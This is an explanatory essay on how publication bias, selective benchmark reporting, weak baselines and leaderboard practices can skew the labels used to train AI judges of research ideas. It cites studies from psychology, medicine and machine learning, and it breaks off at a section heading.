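# Publication bias in AI judges of research ideas

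## What an AI judge of research ideas is, and what it learns from

An idea judge is a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, that reads descriptions of research ideas without their results and predicts which one is better or how likely one is to succeed. Developers have built idea judges for several fields, often for machine learning itself, where "better" usually means a higher score on a benchmark (a standard test for comparing methods). Judges learn much of what they know from published research, which is a skewed sample of what people try. A study that finds an improvement is more likely to be published than one that finds nothing, a tendency called publication bias. A judge may therefore learn to recognise publishable ideas, which is a slightly different skill from recognising ideas that work.

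### Too many ideas to test

Idea judges are in demand because AI systems can produce hypotheses quickly and cheaply, while testing them remains slow and expensive. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay on AI systems that carry out research tasks by themselves, makes this point about science in general. Mathematics is a partial exception because a computer can check a formal proof, whereas an experiment in biology may have to wait for a cell line to grow.

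Machine learning experiments are expensive. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, collected 2,653 experiments that used 171,862 hours on H100 chips, a type of processor common in AI data centres. That is about 65 chip-hours per experiment, mostly on models far smaller than commercial ones. Human labour costs more. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers to carry out one idea each about language models, which took an average of 103 hours per idea. At the study's rates ($20 an hour plus a $600 completion bonus), labour cost roughly $2,700 per idea, before computing costs.

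In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) put an idea judge inside a research agent, an AI system that proposes, programs and runs its own experiments. At each step the agent writes 15 candidate solutions, the judge compares them in a knockout tournament, and the agent fully runs only the winner. Without a judge, the same agent in effect picks at random, so a judge does not have to be very good to be useful.

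### What goes in and what comes out

A team might want to make a small language model better at school mathematics, as measured on three benchmarks. Idea A is to order the training problems from easy to hard. Idea B is to add wrong solutions to the training data, each with a note marking the first mistake. In a pairwise comparison, the judge receives the goal and both descriptions as text and outputs a preference, such as "B", perhaps with a probability of 70%.

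To train such a judge, developers need many pairs of ideas for which the answer is already recorded. This answer is called the label. If the team tries both ideas and B scores higher on two of the three benchmarks, the label for this pair is "B". The judge learns from the pairs in the training set, and the developers hold back other pairs, the test set, to measure its accuracy.

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, built a judge very close to this sketch. They took pairs of ideas and their results from conference papers and labelled the idea that won on more benchmarks as the better one. Both ideas in a pair had to come from the same paper, because two papers may differ in settings unrelated to the ideas. They dropped ties and told the model that wrote the descriptions to leave out the results. Every test pair included at least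 one idea published after June 1, 2024, their base model's knowledge cutoff, so the judge could not simply have memorised the answer.

Judges compare pairs of ideas because scoring each idea separately, though more informative, is harder. Foster and colleagues found in early experiments that language models were unreliable at forecasting absolute results. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* that no universal criterion exists for scoring a single idea, and that comparing two is easier. But a pairwise verdict doesn't show whether either idea is any good, since B can beat A even when both make the model worse. To assess whether an idea works at all, the judge has to compare it with the baseline, the existing method that the idea is supposed to improve on.

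Predicting whether an idea will work requires a base rate, the share of all ideas tried that succeed. If one idea in ten beats its baseline, a forecaster who knows nothing else about an idea should give it a 10% chance, and should change that estimate only for reasons specific to the idea. A judge whose training examples succeed eight times in ten will start with an estimate that is too high. Dataset designers often fix the share of successes, which makes the true base rate hard to infer from the data. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had AI models propose 288 ideas and asked for half of them to lower the score, so the proportion of improvements in their data is weak evidence of how often ordinary proposals succeed.

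A judge is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often the outcomes occur, so that about seventy of every hundred ideas it gives a 70% chance succeed. A judge can rank ideas well and still be badly calibrated. Bansal and colleagues found a similar problem when models predicted the size of a change instead of a probability. The best of their five models, Claude Opus 5.5, accounted for about half of the variance in outcomes, which is useful for ranking, but it predicted a change of about 1.2 standard deviations when the real change was two. Ranking is enough for an agent that must run one of 15 candidates, but a lab deciding whether any of them is worth running also needs the predicted values to be accurate.

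Developers can also use a judge as a reward model, whose scores train or steer another model. Tong and colleagues did this with a generator that reads a paper and writes several follow-up ideas. The judge compares each idea with every other, and an idea's share of wins becomes its reward. Training then pushes the generator towards the kind of idea that wins. This use is riskier than choosing which ideas to test. In Foster and colleagues' agent, the chosen candidate goes on to a real experiment, so a bad choice shows up as a bad score. Tong and colleagues' training loop contains no experiment, so the generator learns from the judge's mistakes without that check.

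### Where the labels come from

Wen and colleagues used the numbers that researchers report in their own papers. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) also trained models on benchmark outcomes to pick the winner from a pair of ideas.

Other developers take labels from reception, meaning how other people responded to the work. Reception includes citations, acceptance decisions and reviewers' ratings. Tong and colleagues paired papers from the same field and period and labelled the one with significantly more citations as better. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, sorted journals in eight social sciences into four tiers of prestige. They trained models to use a short pitch of an article's research question to predict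 the tier of the journal that published the article.

The remaining source is execution, where someone carries out the idea and records what happens, whether it succeeds or fails. Wang and colleagues, Bansal and colleagues, and Foster and colleagues measured their judges against outcomes of this kind.

Developers choose among these kinds of labels largely by what they cost to collect. Tong and colleagues extracted 720,341 labelled pairs from citation counts, and Wen and colleagues extracted 6,000 training pairs from conference papers. Bansal and colleagues ran all of their ideas and ended up with 269 usable ones. The great advantage of execution labels is that failures can be recorded on the same terms as successes, but only if people keep them. Wang and colleagues urge researchers to preserve the experiments that did not improve performance. Execution also does not remove every kind of selection.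 Foster and colleagues labelled each candidate by the best score that it or any of its descendants reached. They acknowledge that their agent had spent more effort on candidates with strong early scores, which gave those candidates more chances to score well later.

### Four questions that are easy to confuse

For idea B, the one with the marked mistakes, we can ask whether it works, whether a journal or conference would publish it, whether other researchers would cite it, and whether experts like the sound of it. The answers overlap, and people often use one in place of another, but an idea can do well on one question and badly on another.

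Whether an idea works depends on the set-up in which someone tries it. Wang and colleagues give an example involving Muon, an optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training). A simple statistical predictor forecast that a variant of Muon would help, because most similar changes had helped in other set-ups. But the target system already used Muon, and the variant made it worse. When the set-up is fixed, an idea's result seems reasonably stable. Bansal and colleagues had two different AI models program the same 66 ideas, and for 58 of them the two results were within a quarter of a standard deviation of each other.

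Publication is weaker evidence that something works than it may seem. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) retested 274 positive claims from 164 published papers and found a statistically significant result in the original direction for 151 of them (55%). A failed replication does not prove the original claim false, and the rate comes from social and behavioural science, so it may differ in machine learning. Still, the result shows that a label for "published as a positive result" can differ a good deal from one for "holds up when someone else tries it". Reviewers may also reject a real improvement because it is small and seems dull.

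Gong and colleagues object to citations as a label because they build up over years and depend partly on the venue's prestige and the authors' networks, none of which shows whether an untested idea deserves attention. They use journal tier instead, which they treat as an institutional proxy for how a field evaluates work, not as a measure of merit. They warn that a model trained on it may inherit a bias toward incremental work and dominant paradigms.

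Si and colleagues had expert reviewers score research ideas before anyone had tried them, and had reviewers from a similar population score the finished projects. On a ten-point scale for effectiveness, scores for ideas written by a language model fell from 6.0 to 4.1 once reviewers could see experiments, while scores for ideas written by human experts stayed at about 4.8. In most cases, an idea's scores before and after execution were only weakly related. The later scores are still opinions, though informed by results, and the study covered only 43 projects. Even so, it is good evidence that experts' opinions of a proposal are a poor substitute for testing it.

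An AI judge learns to predict its labels, and its calibration is measured against those same labels. Gong and colleagues report that their models are more confident when they are right, and that this confidence is calibrated. Being right here means naming the correct journal tier, so a prediction of 90% is an estimate of the chance that the article appeared in that tier, not the chance that its finding is true.

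### The worry

Reported results are the deceptive case because they seem to show directly whether an idea works, but they include only what somebody published. Suppose twenty groups try idea B over a few years. Four see a gain and publish it. Sixteen see no gain, and only one of them publishes. A judge trained on the literature sees five papers on idea B, four of them reporting success, although the idea failed in sixteen of the twenty attempts. The judge can't learn about the other fifteen attempts from these papers. The test set comes from the same literature, so a judge that has learned the 80% success rate will look accurate on it. Holding back later papers for the test, as Wen and colleagues did, prevents memorisation but doesn't fix this problem, because the later papers are subject to the same publication bias.

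The filter may also remove some kinds of ideas more than others. Dahl (2026) raises this in a short comment on a study by Chen, Zhao and Cohan, which compared ideas from language models with ideas in published human papers and found that the models proposed connecting neighbouring lines of work far more often. Dahl replies that published papers show only the ideas that survived selection. Connecting two literatures is easy to think of and easy to reject, so such ideas could be rare in print even if researchers often have them. The comment is about a standard of comparison, not a trained judge, and its figure is a schematic that isn't based on estimates. But if the missing attempts differ in kind from the visible ones, a judge could be wrong about which ideas to prefer as well as how often ideas succeed.

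In April, Lee (2026) argued in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* that a language model trained mostly on positive results learns a picture of science in which most experiments succeed, and that this may distort its judgement of which research directions are viable. Lee compares the model with a senior scientist, whose judgement rests on years of unpublished failures, but concedes that written records of failure may not help a language model in the way that experience helps a person. In June, Chauhan (2026) extended the argument to automated research in *Dead Science Walking*. When an AI evaluator decides which hypotheses survive into the next round, any bias in the evaluator acts as a selection pressure on everything that follows.

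Neither Lee nor Chauhan trained or tested an idea judge. Lee describes the paper as a conceptual framework without empirical validation, and Chauhan calls the paper's figures order-of-magnitude estimates. A judge of publishability could still judge the effectiveness of ideas reasonably well, though it would overrate them, because authors have to show evidence to get published and publishable ideas therefore probably work more often than others. Measuring how much publishability and effectiveness differ requires outcomes that publication decisions haven't filtered. Wen and colleagues used such outcomes when they tested their judge on 33 pairs of unpublished ideas that researchers had carried out, but the test was small and every idea was a method for prompting language models.

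## How failed studies go missing from the literature

Researchers as well as journals can keep a null result (a finding that an expected effect did not appear) out of the literature. Researchers may never write the result up, or may write it up but not submit it. If they do submit it, a journal may reject it. They may also change the outcome or the analysis so that the published study reads as a success. The best measurements of publication bias come from social science and medicine, where a funder or regulator sometimes keeps its own record of what researchers tried.

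### The file drawer

In 1959 Theodore Sterling went through four psychology journals and counted 294 articles that used tests of statistical significance. Of these, 286 (97%) reported a significant result, meaning that data like theirs would be unlikely (by convention, less than 5% likely) if there were no real effect. Either psychologists almost always guessed correctly what would work, or many failed studies were missing from the journals.

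*The “file drawer problem” and tolerance for null results* (Rosenthal, 1979) named the problem of unpublished studies and cited Sterling among those who had long suspected that published studies were a biased sample. In the worst case Rosenthal described, journals contain only the 5% of studies that found an effect by chance, while the other 95% sit in file drawers. Suppose researchers run a thousand studies of treatments that do nothing. About fifty will find a significant effect by chance. If only those fifty are published, readers see fifty successes, all of them false, and no failures. Rosenthal did not claim that this described any field. He then asked how many hidden null results it would take to overturn a given finding.

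Positive results still dominated the literature decades after Sterling's count. Lee cites a survey by Daniele Fanelli of more than 4,600 papers published between 1990 and 2007. In that survey, the share of papers reporting positive results passed 80% after 1999 and peaked at 88.6% in 2005.

### Why it takes a list of studies

Counts of published papers can't show how many studies are missing. A literature with nine positive papers for every negative one could come from a field where 90% of studies succeed and every study is published. It could also come from a field where half of studies succeed and a success is nine times as likely to be published as a failure. That multiple is called the selection ratio.

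To tell which studies went missing, researchers need a list of studies drawn up before the results came in. *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) explains why other methods fall short. Researchers can search for unpublished work, but they will find only some of it. They can compare journal articles with dissertations and conference papers, but those may be weaker studies, which journals would have reason to reject whatever the results. Or they can look for suspicious patterns in the published results, but this requires assumptions about the studies they can't see.

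### Most null results never become papers

Franco and colleagues took their list of studies from Time-sharing Experiments in the Social Sciences, a programme sponsored by the US National Science Foundation. Researchers propose survey experiments, reviewers choose among the proposals, and the programme runs the chosen experiments on representative samples of American adults. Every study on the list had therefore passed peer review before it began, and the programme required samples large enough to detect an effect. One survey firm ran nearly all of the studies. These conditions make it hard to argue that the unpublished studies were simply bad.

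The team traced 249 studies from 2002 to 2012. More than a hundred did not appear online, so the team emailed the researchers who ran them. It could analyse 221 of the 249. It called a result strong if the tests supported all or most of the hypotheses, null if all or most failed, and mixed otherwise.

| Result | Studies | Never written up | Written up, not published | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
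| Null | 48 | 31 (65%) | 7 (15%) | 10 (21%) |
| Mixed | 82 | 10 (12%) | 32 (39%) | 40 (49%) |
| Strong | 91 | 4 (4%) | 31 (34%) | 56 (62%) |

Strong results were about three times as likely to be published as null results, which made up 22% of the studies but 9% of the published articles. This distorts the literature, though far less than in Rosenthal's worst case.

Nearly all of the loss happened before any journal was involved. Once authors had written a paper, a null result was about as likely to be published as a strong one (10 of 17 papers, against 56 of 87). The 17 null papers are a small sample and may have been the most publishable of the null results, so these figures don't prove that reviewers treat null and strong results alike. They also don't separate papers that authors never submitted from papers that journals rejected.

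Franco and colleagues received detailed emails from 26 researchers who had obtained null results and not written them up. Fifteen had given up because they thought a null result had no chance of publication, and one of them cited "the discipline's strong preference for p < .05", the usual threshold for statistical significance. Nine had moved on to other projects. The other two eventually used smaller, less representative samples and published results that supported their original hypotheses. The literature therefore includes their positive results but not the null results from their better samples.

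Some studies go missing for reasons other than their results. *An Inception-Cohort Study Quantifying How Many Registered Studies Are Publicly Shared* sampled 169 studies from the Open Science Framework, a website where researchers can register their plans in advance. After at least four years, researchers had shared 104 of them publicly (61.5%). When asked about the rest, they most often gave practical reasons such as lack of time or a change of job, followed by null results and then rejection by reviewers. If lack of time affected successful and failed studies equally, it would shrink the literature without biasing it. But researchers with limited time can choose which projects to drop after seeing the results, as did the nine who told Franco and colleagues that they had moved on to other projects.

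### How researchers rate a null result

Fifteen of those researchers expected journals to turn them down. Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2022) tested in *The Null Result Penalty* whether this expectation is common, and whether researchers also rate such studies lower themselves. They asked 480 economists from leading departments to read short descriptions of four studies, and varied the main result at random. One study gave low-income students $8,000 towards college. Some economists read that the money raised the share who completed a degree by 6.6 percentage points, and others read 1.1 points. The sample and the standard error (a measure of how uncertain the estimate is) stayed the same, so both versions were equally informative.

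The economists judged the null version 14 percentage points less likely to be published, a fall of about a quarter. They also rated its quality and importance lower, each by about a third of a standard deviation. Journal editors, who made up 7% of the sample, marked the null version down by a similar amount.

At least part of the penalty for null results looks like a mistake in statistical reasoning. The penalty grew even when a null result was more surprising, which should have made it more informative and more appealing to journals. Chopra and colleagues told some participants what experts had predicted, and when the experts had expected a large effect, the economists rated a null result's chances of publication a further 6 points lower. In a second experiment, 95 graduate students and early-career researchers rated the null versions of studies as far less precise, although the precision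 was identical.

The studies were hypothetical, only 3.4% of the invited economists took part, and the main question was about what they thought a journal would do, not what they would do as reviewers. Evidence on real reviewers is mixed. Franco and colleagues cite several analyses of medical research that found little or no editorial bias against null findings. Chopra and colleagues cite work by Abel Brodeur and others in which reviewers' recommendations responded to significance thresholds, although the submitted papers already showed signs of selection. An expectation of rejection can enlarge the file drawer even if it is wrong, because an author who holds it may never write the paper.

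### Failures published as successes

A failed study can also be published as if it had succeeded. Detecting this requires a record of what the researchers planned to measure, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has such records for drug trials. Companies must register every trial they intend to use in an application to sell a drug, state in advance how they will measure and analyse the outcome, and hand over the raw data afterwards. Turner, Matthews and colleagues obtained the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants and searched for the matching journal articles (*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, 2008).

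The FDA had judged 38 of the 74 trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36, which it had judged negative or questionable, 22 were never published, 3 were published as failures, and 11 were published as successes. A doctor who read all the journal articles would have seen positive results in 48 of 51 trials (94%), compared with 38 of 74 (51%) by the FDA's count.

Missing trials explain only about half of that gap. If the 11 misleading articles had agreed with the FDA, 37 of the 51 published trials would have been positive, or 73%. The rest of the increase to 94% comes from how authors presented the trials they published. In all 11 trials, the result was not significant on the primary outcome, the measure named in advance as the main test of the drug. Nine of the articles left that result out, and the other two gave more prominence to a better-looking one. Machine learning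 researchers have a similar freedom when they choose which benchmarks to report. For anyone collecting training labels, a failure rewritten as a success is harder to deal with than a missing one, because it adds a paper with the wrong label.

Turner and colleagues also found that selective publication made the drugs look more effective. The average benefit over placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals, 32% higher than the 0.31 in the FDA's data. All 12 drugs still beat placebo when the team pooled the FDA's trials, so the journals had exaggerated real effects. But the exaggeration ranged from 11% for one drug to 69% for another, so even a reader who used the journals only to rank the drugs could have been misled.

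Turner and colleagues excluded articles that covered several trials at once, so a few of the trials they counted as unpublished had appeared in those articles. They also couldn't tell whether companies had held back the missing trials or journals had rejected them.

### Do registered reports test riskier hypotheses?

Another way to estimate the bias is to compare standard papers with registered reports, which a journal accepts based on the study plan, before anyone knows the results. According to Lee, Anne Scheel and colleagues did this for psychology in 2021 and found positive results in 96% of 152 standard papers and 44% of 71 registered reports.

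However, the two groups may be testing different kinds of hypotheses. A format that guarantees publication is most attractive to researchers who suspect their idea will fail or who want to check a finding they doubt. *The Prior Odds of Testing a True Effect in Cognitive and Social Psychology* makes the general point that sets of studies can differ in how likely their hypotheses were to be true, and that this affects how well their results hold up even when the methods are equally good. Some of the 52-point difference could therefore come from differences in the hypotheses tested.

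It can't explain the 96%, though. Psychologists who plan their sample size commonly aim for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. With samples like that, even a field whose hypotheses were all true would get positive results only about 80% of the time. To reach 96% without selection, nearly every hypothesis would have to be true and nearly every study would need a sample large enough to be almost sure of detecting the effect. The gap between 96% and 44% therefore probably overstates publication bias, but a good part of it must come from selection of studies or analyses. The objection also doesn't apply to Turner and colleagues, who compared two accounts of the same trials.

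### Does filtering help readers?

Nobody can read everything, and a journal full of failed experiments might waste more time than it saved. Lee, who wants failures published, grants that it once made sense to leave most of them in the file drawer, because finding a record of someone else's failure took more effort than repeating the experiment.

Heesen and Bright (2025), in *Publication bias is bad for science if not necessarily scientists*, build the strongest version of this defence they can. They imagine a scientist who wants to know the size of an effect, and a literature that prints only significant results. If she knows this rule, she can treat each published number as one selected for significance, give more weight to the possibility that the true effect is near zero, and with enough studies arrive at the right answer. A naive reader who takes the same numbers as a fair sample settles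 on an answer too far from zero, and more papers of the same kind will not correct it.

Heesen and Bright then prove that the informed scientist may prefer the filtered literature. Suppose she only needs to know whether a treatment helps or harms, and each study takes her a little time to read. If the bar for publication is high enough, a single published result practically settles the question, and the null results would add too little to justify the time spent reading them. Heesen and Bright admit that the example is somewhat contrived. When they simulated the more ordinary problem of estimating an effect's size, publishing everything was best if reading took no time. In two of the four settings they show, it stayed best at every reading time they tried. In the other two, filtering was better once studies took long enough to read, and that threshold was higher for the naive reader than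 for the informed one.

Heesen and Bright therefore base their case against publication bias on "go-betweens", their term for people such as journalists, civil servants and consultants who use research without belonging to the field. Working scientists have some idea of what their colleagues leave out, but most go-betweens don't, and much of science's benefit to society comes through them. Heesen and Bright claim only to have shown that there is a case for policies against publication bias, since any particular policy would have its own drawbacks.

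They don't discuss AI, but an idea judge trained on published results seems closer to the go-between than to the informed scientist. Its training data may well include discussions of publication bias, perhaps even Franco and colleagues' paper, but allowing for the missing failures would only lower its score on labels drawn from the same literature. It also doesn't need the filter to save time, because, as Lee points out, a language model can read more than a hundred thousand words in seconds.

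## How machine learning papers choose benchmarks, baselines and results to report

Machine learning researchers usually don't have to declare in advance what they will measure, as drug companies must do with the FDA. They can try an idea on many benchmarks with many settings and decide afterwards what to include in the paper. To count as a success, their result often only has to beat the baseline's score, whereas a result in psychology normally has to be statistically significant.

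*False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke et al., 2025) examined 347 papers from a 2023 medical imaging conference. Over 80% claimed that a new method outperformed others. Only 13% of the image classification papers and 10% of those on segmentation (outlining structures within an image) tested whether the difference was significant. The median gain in classification accuracy was one percentage point, on a median test set of 500 images. In 86% of the classification papers and 53% of the segmentation papers, the team estimated a more than 5% probability that the top-ranked method was no better than the runner-up.

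The team didn't have the papers' raw data, so it used other datasets to estimate how much two models tend to overlap in the images they get right. Its conclusions held when it varied that estimate. But the calculation doesn't account for choices the researchers made before reporting their scores. Significance tests alone wouldn't fix that, because a researcher who runs many comparisons can report only the ones that pass. The review *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) lists uncorrected multiple comparisons as one reason claims of significance can mislead.

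### The best of ten seeds

Training a neural network involves chance, for example in the starting values of its parameters and the order of the training data. A number called the random seed fixes these choices. The same method usually gets a slightly different score with each seed.

Suppose methods A and B both average 70% on a benchmark, with a standard deviation of one point between seeds. The inventors of A run A with ten seeds and report the best score, but run B only once. If all eleven scores come from the same distribution, B's single run has a 1 in 11 chance of being the highest, so A wins 91% of the time. If that distribution is normal, the best of ten scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so A will look about 1.5 points better than B on average. This is a larger gain than the median in the medical imaging papers. If the inventors also reported the best of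 ten for B, A would win half the time and the expected gain would be zero.

The same thing happens when the ten attempts are ten versions of an idea and the researchers drop the nine that did worse. Part of the best version's measured lead may be real, because some versions are better than others, but part is still luck. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) compares having more test-set access than others to buying more lottery tickets. Failed versions rarely leave a public trace, so it is hard to measure how often researchers drop them.

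### The best three of ten benchmarks

Suppose the inventors of A treat both methods equally but test them on ten benchmarks and report three. On each benchmark, A is as likely to win as to lose. A would have a 12.5% chance of winning all three if the inventors picked them in advance, but the chance rises to 94.5% if they pick after seeing the results, because A then needs to win only at least three of the ten. If the differences between the methods follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point, A's three best results will show an average gain of about 1.1 points.

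Even a worse method can pass, because if A has only a 30% chance of winning on each benchmark, it still has a 62% chance of at least three wins. These figures assume independent benchmarks. Choosing among similar benchmarks helps less.

Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, tested how much selecting favorable datasets could improve a method's apparent rank. They ran 13 forecasting methods on 13 datasets. With four datasets, the number they say most studies report, they could make 6 of the methods look like the best and 10 look like one of the top three. Using six datasets instead of three cut the risk of naming the wrong winner by about 40%, but 10 methods could still reach the top three. These figures don't measure how often researchers select datasets this way. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018), which describes a widely used collection of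 time series datasets, includes a deliberately worthless method that beats the standard baseline on all twenty datasets chosen to favor it. The paper adds that an outsider can hardly ever tell whether researchers chose their datasets fairly.

Selective reporting works so well because an average often depends on a few datasets. Oh (2026), in *Position*, compared up to 20 leading models on each of ten public leaderboards, pair by pair. In more than half of the pairs, the model with the better average failed at least one of three lenient checks. A model failed if its lead was tiny compared with the variation between tasks, if it won on 60% of the tasks or fewer, or if removing a fifth of the tasks or fewer could reverse the order. On the leaderboard that Oh examined most closely, failures were most common among the top ten models, where researchers most often claim a new record.

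### Weak baselines

A new method can also outperform a baseline because the baseline is weak. The most thorough count of such cases comes from research on partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as the speed and pressure of a fluid change over space and time. Standard numerical methods solve these equations approximately, often by dividing space into a grid. A finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. Many researchers have trained neural networks to produce solutions faster.

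McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, set two rules for a fair comparison. Researchers must compare the machine learning solver with the standard solver at equal accuracy or equal running time, and the standard solver must be efficient for the problem. A team can easily break the first rule by accident if it generates training data with a slow, very accurate solver, trains a faster but less accurate network, and reports the speed-up. But the standard solver would also run faster on a coarser grid. McGreivy and Hakim point out that such a comparison could make a method look orders of magnitude faster than itself.

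They searched for every article up to April 2023 that used machine learning to solve a fluid-related equation and compared its speed with that of a standard method. They found 82:

| Outcome | Articles |
|---|---|
| Claimed to beat the standard method | 76 |
| – against a weak baseline | 60 |
| – against a possibly weak baseline | 2 |
| – in a fair comparison | 14 |
| Similar or mixed results | 2 |
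| Claimed to do worse | 4 |

Of the articles, 93% claimed to outperform a baseline, and 79% of those claims were based on comparisons with a weak one. Fair comparisons tended to show smaller gains.

McGreivy and Hakim then repeated the comparisons from ten articles with stronger baselines. In seven of the ten, the standard method beat the neural network, so labels taken from those seven articles would have recorded the wrong winner. One network with a claimed speed-up of about 80 times was slightly slower than a good standard solver, which its developers also found when they tried a stronger baseline. Another network's speed-up fell from 1,000 times to 7 times. The ten articles were not a random sample, since McGreivy and Hakim concentrated on highly cited work on simple problems in one or two dimensions.

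The review also looked for unreported failures. McGreivy and Hakim compared the 76 winning articles with 60 articles on physics-informed neural networks, a popular technique that is well known to be much slower than standard solvers on this kind of problem. Of the 76 winners, 61 (80%) mentioned speed or computing requirements relative to standard methods in the abstract. Only 5 of the other 60 (8%) did so, and only 7 mentioned them anywhere. McGreivy and Hakim argue that the second group's authors must have known about the difference, because they had run a standard solver to generate their own data. These authors may have innocently left out what everyone in the field already knows. Either way, a reader who collects results from these papers would miss the unfavorable comparisons.

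Some papers reported that their method did worse than a baseline but made this result hard to find. Three compared their method with a weaker baseline in the abstract and a stronger one in the main text or appendix, so a label based on the abstract could differ from one based on the full paper.

McGreivy and Hakim judged the baselines themselves, which leaves room for disagreement. They emailed each article's authors, received 15 replies, six of them disagreeing, and changed several entries as a result. They describe their findings on unreported failures as evidence, not proof. Their review covers one specialised area, where they think many machine learning researchers lack the expertise to choose a good baseline, so the 79% figure may not apply to machine learning as a whole.

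### Gains that shrink under equal tuning

In mainstream machine learning, the baseline is often a well-known method that has been poorly tuned. Most methods have hyperparameters, which are settings that researchers choose before training. An important one is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model's parameters. If a researcher spends weeks adjusting a new method but copies the baseline's settings from an old paper, the comparison partly measures the extra tuning.

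Researchers have known for years that a new method can look better than its baseline because it was tuned more carefully. In 2017, Gábor Melis and colleagues retuned several language models based on the LSTM, a type of neural network common at the time, and found that the standard LSTM did best. Two published improvements had come from more careful tuning. In 2021, Robin Schmidt and colleagues found that unequal tuning could explain most of the speed-ups claimed for new optimisers.

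*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) found much the same for the optimisers used to train today's language models. It compared AdamW, long the standard choice, with ten rivals, several of which had been claimed to be up to twice as fast. Adjusting only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. Against a well-tuned AdamW, no rival was more than 1.4 times as fast, and at 1.2 billion parameters the advantage fell to about 1.1 times. The best new optimisers, including Muon, were still faster than AdamW, so the papers were often right that a new optimiser was faster but overstated how much faster it was.

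Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, studied LoRA, which adapts a large language model by training small added matrices instead of all its parameters. Of 64 papers proposing or studying improved versions of LoRA, 46 used a fixed learning rate, and only one tuned all three main settings. Lee, Ko and colleagues tuned nine of the improved versions and plain LoRA on four kinds of task, with models of up to 13 billion parameters. Once each had a suitable learning rate, the methods' best scores were within 1–2% of one another, and none was consistently better than plain LoRA.

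Testing two methods with identical settings can look fair but still decide which one wins. In the experiments of Lee, Ko and colleagues, the best learning rate for one LoRA variant differed from plain LoRA's by a factor of ten, so any single rate will favour one of them. In *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), a variant called LoRA-GA scored 64% on a school mathematics benchmark at a very low learning rate, while plain LoRA scored 53%. Better settings for plain LoRA removed the relative advantage of such variants.

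The results of re-evaluations also depend on researchers' choices. Wen, Hall and colleagues found the optimiser Muon faster than its rival Mars, but another team found the reverse at about the same time. Wen, Hall and colleagues think the difference comes largely from the amount of data processed at each step. Some practices that textbooks forbid may matter less than unequal tuning effort. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) found that tuning on the test set rarely changed the ranking of models, as long as researchers tuned all of them on the same data.

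### Many private entries on a public leaderboard

A public leaderboard doesn't necessarily solve these problems, even though an independent organisation runs the test. On Chatbot Arena, one of the best-known leaderboards for language models, users ask a question and vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The votes are converted into a score for each model. A model that leads another by 50 points should win about 57% of the contests between them.

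*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) audited the Chatbot Arena leaderboard using data on 2 million contests and 243 models. It found that some companies had tested many versions of a model privately and published only the score of the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions in the months before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10 over the same period. The audit found no private versions from academic labs. It also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the leaderboard's data, while 83 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) shared about 30%. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

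Singh and colleagues simulated a company that privately tests 20 versions of a model and keeps the best, which raised its score by about 50 points. They also entered the same model twice under different names, and the two copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

The leaderboard's operators, now called Arena, disputed much of this. They said that any company could test as many versions as capacity allowed, and that their policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. They argued that the gap between the two identical copies was ordinary noise, because the scores had overlapping margins of error. In their own simulation, the gain from private testing was about 11 points after 50 versions and 3,000 votes, and they said it would shrink towards zero as new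 votes came in. But they promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, they would mark the released model's score as provisional until it collected 2,000 new votes.

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as bias. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from the operators' side, objects that an earlier version of the simulation, which showed a gain of about 100 points, mixed luck in the votes with real differences between model versions. The operators count only luck as bias, since helping a company find its best model is part of a benchmark's job. That definition works well for someone choosing a chatbot but is less helpful for someone comparing the ideas behind two models, because a company that tried 27 versions has an advantage over one that tried a single version even if every vote is accurate. New votes also can't correct most results in machine learning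 papers, which come from fixed test sets that researchers score once.

The model on the leaderboard may not be the one released to the public. In April 2025, the leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made clear that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). They then added the public version separately.

### Effort and choice in the labels

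Developers of idea judges take their labels from results tables and leaderboards, as in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*. Method A may be labeled the winner over method B because it is better, or because its inventors tuned it for longer, ran it more times, or chose benchmarks that suited it.

Researchers usually want their own method to win, so when a pair compares a paper's new idea with a baseline, these errors mostly favour the new idea. A large training set would average out most random errors, but it won't remove this bias. When each idea comes from a paper by its own inventors, some of the bias cancels, and the label partly reflects which team put in more effort. In both cases, the labels should usually still be right when the real difference is large. They are least trustworthy for gains of a point or two, which is about the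 typical gain in the medical imaging papers.

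## What selective publication does to a learned prediction

A judge trained on published machine learning results would overrate ideas if failures were published less often than successes. This would happen even if every published result were correct, with strong baselines, equal tuning and benchmarks chosen in advance. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability given new information, gives the size of the error.

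### How much the filter adds

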